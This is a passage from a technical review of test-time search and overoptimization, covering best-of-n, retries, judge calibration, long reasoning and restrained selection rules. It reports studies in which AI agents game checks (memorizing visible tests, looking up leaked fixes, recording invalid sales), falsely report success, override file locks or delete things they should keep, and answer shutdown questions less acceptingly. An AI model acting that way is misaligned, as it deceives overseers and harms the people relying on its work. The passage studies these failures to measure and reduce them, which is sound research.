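The best limit on attempts is low because programs that pass on later attempts are less likely to be right. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and that the rest were hard, with a rate of 13%. The tests accepted every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that a program that passes on the first attempt is right about 84% of the time. That falls to 58% on the second attempt and 37% by the fifth, because nearly all the easy tasks have already produced a passing program.

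A pass is worth accepting only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a false pass divided by the value of a right answer. When c = 4, the threshold is 80%, so in this example only the first attempt is worth making. A system can easily record which attempt passed, and a late pass is a good reason to examine the answer more closely.

Iyengar's paper, from October 2026, covers more kinds of checks. It measures the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues had plotted the share of passing programs that are wrong. The share Iyengar measured rose with the model's ability. On HumanEval, it went from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking 17 models by this error rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by ability.

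The two findings are compatible. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If every right program passes, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model does better because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass.

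This advantage disappears on tasks that are too hard for both models. If each writes a correct program 1% of the time, about 40% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. A false-pass rate measured on last year's model can therefore make a check look much safer than it is. Training against the check can raise the rate. In the ideal solution with β = 0.5, a false-pass rate of 2% under the reference policy becomes 13% under the trained policy. Iyengar's data do not show how much of the measured rise comes from such training.

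With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. This recalibration removed the effect, with only 9 of the 19 reward models passing the larger model's wrong answers more often. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust, so a team that relies on one has to write better tests.

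Adding judges may not help either. Iyengar compared a single verdict, chosen at random from those of eight language-model judges, with a majority vote of nine such verdicts. On 500 MATH problems, voting raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting makes a wrong answer more likely to pass when most judges accept it. At a high retry limit, voting lowers precision whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

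Voting barely changed final accuracy on MATH (−0.3 to +0.1 percentage points). On GPQA, where the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Before adding more judges, a team can check whether only a few judges or most of them accept its wrong answers.

### Exact checkers and incomplete specifications

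A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. If it works correctly, no invalid proof passes, so f is zero and the precision is 100% however rarely the model finds a proof. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat proof checkers as a separate case, in which the only downside of more retries is the compute they use. A checker that rejects some valid proofs, for example because it runs out of time, lengthens the search but doesn't make it less reliable.

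If the checker never passes a wrong proof, the divergence no longer levels off. When one attempt in a million passes, the divergence from the trained policy is 13.8 nats, and any other feature may be up to a million times as common in accepted proofs as in ordinary output. The checker guarantees nothing about the text beyond the statement it checked.

That statement may not capture what people wanted. Suppose a team asks for a sorting program together with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the team forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If the model writes a real sorting program with a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, and the empty-list program with a valid proof once in 1,000, about 91% of the accepted programs will be useless. The false-pass formula still applies, with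 f as the share of unwanted answers that meet the written specification. Adding the missing requirement can help here, but more retries can't.

Robotics has the same problem, and its checks depend on more assumptions that could be wrong. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and concludes that formal checks can give strong guarantees only if the written criteria, the estimate of the robot's surroundings and the model of its motion all represent the task accurately.

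### Attempts that act in the world

The rejected attempts discussed so far are drafts that the system deletes. A program that fails its tests in a sealed environment harms nobody, so only the accepted program matters. But an agent may also send emails, change a live database, place orders or move a robot arm, and the effects of these actions remain even when the attempt fails the check.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful attempt in 64 is 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6.2%. To keep this chance below 1%, the designer would have to reduce the risk to about 0.016% per attempt or allow no more than ten attempts.

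When independent attempts act, their expected total harm is always 1/Z times that of one attempt, because the system makes 1/Z attempts on average. An acceptance rate of 2% multiplies the expected harm by 50, even if the check has nothing to do with harm and the final result is flawless. For drafts, the expected harm of the returned answer rises by a factor of 1/Z only in the worst case.

Real attempts are often not independent. The first may leave a half-finished database change or a locked account, so the second starts from a situation the policy rarely encountered in training. Some effects also appear only when there are many attempts. For example, 64 login attempts in a minute can shut down an account, even though a single attempt is harmless.

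Wan and colleagues note that a single wrong action can damage a robot, so verification often has to happen before the task is finished. Some of the methods in their survey test a planned movement for collisions before the robot carries it out. The system can then reject or revise a dangerous plan before it causes harm. This check works only for harms that the system can predict from the plan, and a check on the final result can't replace it.

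Penalizing the impact of each attempt does not limit the total impact of repeated attempts. Suppose that training taught a trading program to avoid any order that moves a price by more than 0.1%. If the program places 64 buy orders in repeated attempts to reach its target, the price may rise by 6.6% even though each order stays within the limit. The program measures each order's impact from the price just before that order, so it treats the effects of earlier orders as part of the normal starting state.

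Retrying can also favour the attempts that the penalty was supposed to discourage. Suppose a trained agent acts cautiously in 95% of attempts and forcefully in the other 5%, for instance by overriding another user's file lock. If cautious attempts pass the check 1% of the time and forceful ones 40%, about 68% of the accepted attempts will be forceful.

A cumulative penalty would measure impact relative to the state of the world before the first attempt, or to what would have happened if the system had never started. It would count rejected attempts as well as the accepted one. It would also cover parallel copies and restarts, since otherwise each new session would reset the total.

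The designer still has to decide how to add up the effects. Measuring only the net difference from the starting point gives the agent a reason to clean up, for example by deleting the temporary accounts it created. But it may miss harm that cleaning up doesn't undo, such as when the agent deletes 64 messages from the sent folder after people have read them. Adding up the impact of every action catches this harm but gives no credit for repairs. A reasonable compromise is to use the net difference for changes that the agent can fully reverse and a running total for everything else. The running total needs a fixed limit, and the system has to stop when it reaches that limit, even if no attempt has passed.

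## Long reasoning before an answer

In long reasoning, unlike in the other search procedures, the trained policy does the search itself by writing a reasoning trace before the answer. Whether the trace stays within a limit set during training depends on what the KL penalty covered in training and on what the deployed system does to the trace.

### When the training limit covers the reasoning

In the simplest case, a model reasons at deployment as it did in training, where a KL penalty covered every token of the trace. Drawing one trace and one answer then amounts to sampling from the trained policy, so it adds no divergence beyond what training produced. This is true whether the trace has 200 tokens or 20,000, provided that training produced traces of both lengths.

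Many models now let users choose how much reasoning effort to use, and training can cover the higher settings too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three reasoning modes, each trained with its own length penalty and context window. A developer can measure the divergence in each mode separately, whereas a measurement from the shortest mode alone gives little evidence about the divergence in the longest.

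The limit becomes less reliable when a system extends reasoning past the lengths used in training. Raising the token cap changes only the traces that would have hit the old cap. If 3% of traces hit the cap in training, the other 97% come out as before, but the 3% continue into text that training may never have scored. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describe recipes that leave overlong outputs out of the training loss, so a KL term in that loss would not apply to them either.

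Forcing a model to continue, for example by blocking the marker that ends the trace, is a bigger change. If the model would have stopped with 99% probability, blocking the marker makes every other continuation 100 times as likely, which adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL divergence from the trained policy. Doing this four times adds about 18 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64. The trained policy still generates the text that follows, but in situations that training rarely reached, where the penalty did little to keep the policy near the reference.

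A model can also search inside its own trace by drafting several options, judging them and keeping one. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) saw this in logic puzzles in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Models worked through the clues systematically in the shortest traces, while in the longest they tended to test every possible arrangement and second-guess earlier deductions.

If the KL penalty covered the reasoning trace, the trained policy's divergence already includes the model's selection among its drafts. But nobody outside the model sets the number of drafts. If the model keeps the best of eight independent drafts for each answer, and the system then keeps the best of four answers by the same score, the user gets the best of 32 drafts, though the operator sees only n = 4.

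The effort setting can change how much search is hidden within a single attempt. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on designing machine-learning algorithms. In one group of agents, raising effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the median number of evaluations in a four-hour run from 4 to 16, and the text written from 11,000 to 109,000 tokens. Someone counting attempts from outside the run would count one in both cases. A team can count evaluations in an agent's log, but drafts within the reasoning trace are harder to count, and some providers hide the trace.

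### Training without a KL penalty

Many published recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty, so they don't place this limit on long reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), which later reports often cite, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaced the reward model with a program that checks the final answer, because reward models are prone to reward hacking.

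*MiMo* (2025) also removed the penalty, to let the policy improve further, and reported that training stayed stable. *Olmo 3* (2025) called the removal common practice and reported that it did not cause overoptimization. The Mellum2 report (May 2026) said that recent large open RL systems had converged on leaving the penalty out. Aryabhata 2 left it out because the policy and the reference model did not fit together in the memory of its two GPUs.

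Use of the KL penalty still varies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Scaling Up RL*, which keeps the penalty and resets its reference, argues that the case for removing it often applies to base models that have not yet had supervised fine-tuning. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) disagrees with the reports that training is stable without the penalty. It tested asynchronous RL, where the model learns from text written by slightly older versions of itself, and found that training was unstable without a penalty but stable with two ways of applying one.

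A KL term alone does not show that a policy was trained conservatively, because developers estimate the divergence from samples, and some estimates push training in a slightly wrong direction. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team corrected a common estimator because it could give enormous weight to tokens that the policy made much less likely than the reference did. A Comedy of Estimators found that a form of the penalty with an unbiased gradient gave the best results, both on tasks like those in training and on other tasks.

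Recipes without a KL penalty usually keep a clipping rule, which restricts how far a single update can move a token's probability. The policy can still move any distance from the starting model over thousands of updates, so protection against overoptimization depends mainly on the check that supplies the reward. A team that has the starting model can at least measure the policy's divergence from it after training.

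### A limit per token is not a limit per answer

Training code often handles KL divergence as an average per token. In the objective that DeepSeek-V3.2 gives for GRPO, for example, both the reward term and the KL term are averages over the tokens of an output. By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole output is the sum over its tokens, so the same average allows far more departure in a long trace:

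| Length of trace and answer | Total at 0.01 nats per token | Allowance per token for a total of 5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 5 nats | 0.01 |
| 2,000 tokens | 20 nats | 0.0025 |
| 30,000 tokens | 300 nats | 0.00017 |

A limit of 20 nats is already too loose to protect against rare events, and one of 300 nats has almost no force.

A low average divergence per token can also hide one decisive choice. Suppose that early in a 30,000-token trace, the model either sets out to solve the problem or starts looking for a way around the check. RL raises the probability of the second choice from 1% to 50%, but after either choice the policy writes exactly as the reference would. The total divergence is 1.6 nats, or about 0.00005 nats per token, so a monitor that tracks the average would detect almost no change.

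Small training errors also accumulate through the same sum. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that a policy's shortfall on the KL-penalized objective equals β times its divergence from the ideal policy, summed over steps. A slight mismatch at each token can therefore put a long trace far from the optimum, so calculations that assume ideal training become less reliable as traces get longer.

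Measuring the total takes more samples for long traces. As *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) points out, the log-ratio of an output adds up differences at every token, so its variance grows with length. If those differences are small and roughly independent, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 6 nats for 2,000-token outputs that average 20 nats, and about 24 nats for 30,000-token outputs that average 300. Averaging over 100 of the longer traces gives a standard error of about 2.4 nats.

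### How far the final answer can move

Users often see only the answer, and its divergence may be much smaller than that of the whole output. The chain rule splits the total in two:

KL(trace and answer) = KL(answer) + average KL(trace, given the answer).

The last term is never negative, so the answers alone can't diverge more than the trace and answer together. A model that has learned to write its reasoning in a terse private notation might be 300 nats from the reference and still give the same answers as before. The set of possible answers can also limit how far they diverge. If the reference gives each option in a multiple-choice question at least a 5% chance, no policy's answers can diverge from it by more than log 20, or 3.0 nats.

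For short answers, a team can measure this directly by sampling both models many times and comparing how often each answer appears. Long answers are harder to measure because each answer's probability is an average over all the traces that could lead to it.

Penalizing only the answer tokens, with the trace taken as given, does not keep the answers close to the reference model's. Once a trace reaches the answer B, the trained model and the reference will both write B, so the penalty is close to zero. RL can still raise the share of traces that reach B from 1% to 100%, which moves the distribution of answers 4.6 nats from the reference. A penalty limits this shift only if it covers the reasoning as well, or if it compares how often the two models give each answer across all traces.

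For an agent that acts between stretches of reasoning, the divergence that matters covers those actions as well as the final answer.

### Whether more reasoning means more exploitation

A model that reasons longer has more time to find a shortcut, and also more time to recognize that the user doesn't want it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared low and high reasoning effort in eight settings where a model could score well by unintended means. In one setting, the model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000.

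All six models exploited the settings more often at high effort, but for three the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. The two Claude models cheated less on the sales task when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The Claude models had their highest or joint-highest overall exploitation rates with reasoning turned off, so a little reasoning may be safer than none.

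Reasoning training had a clearer effect than reasoning length. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with their earlier versions and found exploitation rates 32% to 170% higher after RL. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings. The smallest rise, 32%, was for Olmo 3, whose developers had reported no overoptimization after dropping the KL penalty. The missing penalty may not have caused the rise, because Olmo's later version had also gone through preference training and there was no version with a KL penalty for comparison. Still, a model can exploit new tasks more often even when its developers' own measures show no overoptimization.

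Effort made a much larger difference in one experiment with coding agents. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects. In the original benchmark, a project's history could contain the finished fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. Its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

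Each agent attempted each task only once per effort level, but a rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Looking up an existing fix is not always misconduct, since a programmer might welcome it. The tasks, prompts and surrounding software stayed the same, so the higher effort setting alone changed the model's strategy.

The change of strategy can be a good one. In AI4AI-Bench, 8.0% of submissions at the lowest effort level changed the learning algorithm itself, compared with 64.0% at the highest. This was the most rewarding kind of change in the benchmark. Of the 19 failed submissions, 12 were at the two lowest effort levels. Higher effort seems to make agents attempt more ambitious strategies, and the task and its checks determine whether those include exploits.

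Agents also check their work more at higher effort, but their checks can miss important mistakes. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, GLM-5.2 was asked to clean up a code repository. It passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed something it was supposed to preserve.

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. They varied the reasoning budget they requested and, separately, sampled five answers to each question without requesting a budget and ranked them by length. On trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. The ranking by length is weaker evidence that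 longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when an attempt is already going wrong.

Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As reasoning lengthened, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, for o3. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. The researchers note that earlier studies generally found that longer reasoning improved capability and robustness, and they recommend testing safety across the full range of reasoning lengths. A test with short reasoning can miss behaviour that users will see with longer reasoning, and vice versa.

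A model's instructions can affect how often it cheats more than its reasoning effort does. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. They held reasoning effort at a medium level. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On harder tasks in large codebases, letting the model end the attempt and ask for human help cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%.

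### Agent runs that last for hours

Agents can now spend hours on a single request. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave them 20 software tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting a large program in another language. Agents had between 2 and 10 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software tried each task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, and the best combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs. The models wrote about 148,000 tokens per run on average, so an allowance of 0.01 nats per token would permit almost 1,500 nats.

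A language model helped audit every run for cheating. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2%, or 132 runs, the submitted work contained a clear bypass of the checks. None of those 132 earned reward. Before release, the benchmark's builders had used an adversarial agent to look for loopholes in the tasks. They also blocked some shortcuts during the runs and kept the strictest tests hidden.

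The result is good evidence for those defences, but it does not show that the agents were safe. With weaker checks, some of the 132 bypasses could have passed as finished work. Desai and colleagues also treat their rates as lower bounds, because the audit could find only exploits that left a trace or set off an alarm. An exploit that escaped both the tests and the audit would have counted as a genuine success.

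Exploitation varied by model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The experiment did not vary run length independently, so it cannot show whether longer runs cause more attempts. Longer runs were not more successful. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by tokens used, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Agents that get stuck use more tokens, which may explain the difference.

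In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied how agents perform as they keep working against tests they can see. In each of 30 programming tasks, the visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the instructions require. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points across three search strategies. Further search did not reliably close the gap, and widened it in several settings.

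In one run, a search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But it then selected a program that had memorized the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed in combination, so the hidden tests also caught ordinary mistakes in programs that scored well on the visible tests.

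Mistakes can carry over when an agent keeps building on its own work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents chains of 5 to 15 requests on the same code, each with a budget of several hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts. Zeng and colleagues had to strengthen their checks before release because several of their own test attacks earned credit without completing the task. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success, having tested the code only against their own expectations.

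## Restraining the search itself

Better checks make a search safer, but most selectors still make mistakes. A designer can limit the damage by drawing fewer candidates or by changing how the system chooses among them. The right amount of restraint depends on how well the selector ranks answers to the same prompt, so this ranking ability is the first thing to measure.

### Testing the selector on its actual task

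Developers often check a judge model by correlating its scores with trusted scores across a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can mislead. GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers per prompt from Llama models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the answer with the highest GPT-5 score captured only 21% of the gain over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

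The correlation was high mainly because some prompts get better answers than others. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation rises when the judge and the reference agree about which prompts have good answers, but best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

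Landesberg then compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

A within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 was enough to capture roughly half of the possible gain. Recalibrating the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but it did not help select better answers, because a rescaling that keeps the order of the scores cannot change which answer comes first.

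The test candidates should resemble those the system will compare. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain that the judge captured rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. In a small pilot that drew all four answers from a single model, as most deployed systems do, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured just 2.2% of the possible gain. The 2.2% figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

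Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, can help. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the gain captured from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a best-of-4 test that compared every pair and counted the tokens used, so a team has to test the format and number of candidates it plans to use. A weak selector can move the system as far from the trained policy as a strong one (up to 0.64 nats for best-of-4) while bringing much less improvement.

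### A margin for one answer is too small for many

Suppose training used a pessimistic score, equal to the estimated reward minus two standard deviations of its error. If the errors are normally distributed, the score of a single answer is still too high 2.3% of the time. A designer might build the same margin into the selector at deployment. But with 64 candidates and independent errors, the chance that at least one score is still too high is

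1 − (1 − 0.0228)^64 ≈ 77%.

Keeping the original 2.3% for the whole set takes a margin of about 3.4 standard deviations:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one error exceeds 2 standard deviations | Margin that keeps this chance at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 9% | 2.5 |
| 16 | 31% | 3.0 |
| 64 | 77% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 4.1 |

If all 64 answers are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error, and its score is too high 77% of the time. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the winner's score is too high about a third of the time. The required margin also depends on how the errors are distributed. If they have exponential tails, the margin rises from 2.2 standard deviations for one answer to 5.1 for 64.

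Subtracting the same margin from every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking. It matters only if the system compares the winner with a fixed standard, for example to decide whether to answer at all. To change which candidate wins, the margin has to grow with each candidate's uncertainty. Suppose answer A scores 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and answer B scores 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a margin of two standard deviations, B wins by 0.9 to 0.8, but with a margin of 3.4 standard deviations, A wins by 0.66 to 0.48.

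In practice, teams have to estimate the uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. One pessimistic selector used the lowest of the five scores, and the other used their average minus λ times their variance. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws and used a larger reward model as the source of true reward. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they also tested reward models trained with 25% of the labels wrong. With those labels, selecting by the average alone led to overoptimization, but neither pessimistic selector did.

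A fixed λ probably worked for so many draws because the variance grows with the square of a disagreement, so it penalizes large errors heavily. If one of the five models overrates an answer by e and the others are right, the average rises by 0.2e and the variance by 0.16e². With λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used, any lone error above 2.5 lowers the answer's score. But if all five models make the same error, as models trained on the same comparisons may, the variance is zero and the score rises by the full error. The ensemble protected less well in reinforcement learning, where the same selectors reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

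*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a margin by training the reward model against the search. Each training step runs best-of-n with the current reward model, then adjusts the model to lower the winners' scores relative to those of ordinary answers. A second term in the training loss keeps the model consistent with the human preference data, which prevents it from simply lowering every score. On a summarization task, this raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The paper's guarantee applies only where the preference data cover the answers that the search selects. The training also uses a particular n and policy, so a team that changes either should repeat it.

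### Choosing the number of draws

A designer who keeps the selector as it is can still decide when to stop drawing. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for this called HedgeTune. It relies on their theorem that true reward turns at most once as n grows. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of answers and get both the proxy reward and the true reward for each. The true reward can come from people or from a judge that is too expensive to use on every request.
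2. Replace each proxy reward with its rank u, between 0 and 1, among the policy's answers.
3. For a given n, average the true reward times (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) over the sample. The result has the same sign as the slope of the true-reward curve.
4. Find the n at which this average is zero, and round it to a whole number.

As n increases, an answer becomes more common if 1 + n · log u is positive and less common if it is negative. At n = 8, answers above the 88th percentile become more common and the rest become less common. At the peak, the true reward gained from the answers becoming more common exactly offsets the true reward lost from the others.

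Suppose an answer whose proxy score has rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a true reward of u − 0.5 · u^20. True reward then rises with the proxy score up to about the 89th percentile and falls after it. The average true reward under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − 0.5 · n/(n + 20), which peaks near n = 8. It is 0.48 for a single draw, 0.75 for best-of-8, 0.60 for best-of-64, and 0.51 for best-of-1,000.

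The theorem needs a condition that Khalaf and colleagues do not state. It holds if true reward has at most one turning point across the percentiles, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 30th and 50th percentiles and between the 90th and 95th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.250 with one draw, 0.253 with two, 0.212 with five, 0.259 with 13 and 0.237 with 20, so the curve turns three times. Since a team cannot be sure in advance that the condition is met, it should use the labelled sample to compute the whole curve instead of looking for a single zero.

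The labelled sample has to include enough high-scoring answers, because best-of-64 mostly returns answers from the top few percent. A random sample of 1,000 labelled answers therefore gives an estimate about as precise as 31 answers drawn directly from the best-of-64 system. Labelling extra high-scoring answers, and weighting them to correct for the oversampling, makes better use of the labelling budget. The estimate is an average over prompts, and the best n for one prompt may be harmful for another.

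HedgeTune can also set the strength of two milder search procedures. One is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 it returns an ordinary sample, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. At the best λ, the proxy reward and the true reward are uncorrelated among the returned answers. If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches the usual exponential weighting, applied to the sampled policy instead of the reference policy. More computation then improves the approximation without strengthening the optimization, as in anchored tree search.

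Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, μ. For each request, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. If the selector scores answers by their percentile rank, the output distribution is within 0.007 nats of the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with the same average score. A developer can therefore imitate training at different values of β by changing μ, without training a new model each time. No answer can become more than μ + 1 times as likely, and μ + 1 is also the average number of candidates drawn.

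Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that had learned only from demonstrations. In one test, they reversed the proxy's ranking for the top 5% of answers and left the rest correct. With about 50 draws, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a test with trained reward models, they found settings that avoided the decline by simply trying different ones, without HedgeTune. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was no search.

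### Replacing the selection rule

In best-of-n, raising n makes the candidates more likely to include a good answer, but it also gives the selector more chances to make a large error. Huang and colleagues analyse this trade-off and propose a rule that separates the two effects.

They bound how far the deployed system's true reward can fall below that of a better policy, the target. The bound depends on two quantities. The first is ε, the root-mean-square difference between the proxy and true rewards on the sampled policy's answers. The second is a coverage coefficient, C, which is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the sampled policy, averaged over the target's answers. If the sampled policy gives a good answer one time in 16, and the target gives only good answers, in the same relative proportions as the sampled policy, C is 16.

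Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has a bad case in which its true reward falls short of the target's by at least

¼ · √C · ε.

With C = 16 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.1 when rewards can range from 0 to 1. More draws can't remove it, because they provide no new information about the true reward.

The shortfall of best-of-n can be much larger. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

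C/n + ε · √n.

As n grows, the first term falls because a good answer is more likely to turn up, but the second rises because selection favours overrated answers. Even at the best n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so reducing the selector's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the shortfall by a factor of 100. Best-of-n does better if the target makes no single answer much more likely than the sampled policy does. In that case, a suitable n brings it within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result.

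The rule that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, weights answers linearly instead of choosing the highest score:

π_sys(y) = π(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β).

Here π is the sampled policy, r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the restraint. The threshold λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This rule maximizes the average proxy reward minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from π. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.55. The system then never returns an answer that scores below 0.55, and the best answers become about 4.5 times as likely as under π. For any spread of scores between 0 and 1, this β prevents an answer from becoming more than 11 times as likely. A KL penalty with the same β allows an answer to become up to about 22,000 times as likely.

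The chi-squared divergence works well here because it bounds the selector's average error. For any policy, that error is at most ε times the square root of the policy's average density ratio to π. The chi-squared divergence is this average ratio minus one, so a policy with a higher bound on its error gets a larger penalty.

To apply the rule, the system draws N candidates and sorts their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the candidates in random order and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts, or an extra unselected draw if it accepts none. The number of draws needed is roughly 1/β, times a logarithmic factor. Once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

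√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

Choosing β = ε/√C reduces this to the order of √C · ε, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve. A team rarely knows C or ε, so it has to tune β on examples whose true reward is known. It can then choose N based on its compute budget.

Huang and colleagues call the method scaling-monotonic, meaning that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. If a system with few draws happens to do better than the guarantee, extra draws may still lower its true reward, but not below the guaranteed level.

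They tested the rule on the GSM8K word problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models as selectors. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with a single answer, for best-of-8,192 and for InferenceTimePessimism with the same budget and the best β:

| Selector | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
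| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The rule clearly helped with the weakest selector, mostly by preventing harm, but made no significant difference with the two strongest. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n can do nearly as well in such cases. They expect larger differences on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but have not tested this.

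Which method is best also depends on the measure. Sriraman and Block prove that earlier restrained methods are suboptimal when judged by win rate instead of average reward. They propose a simple variant of best-of-n that is optimal by this measure and removes reward hacking.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

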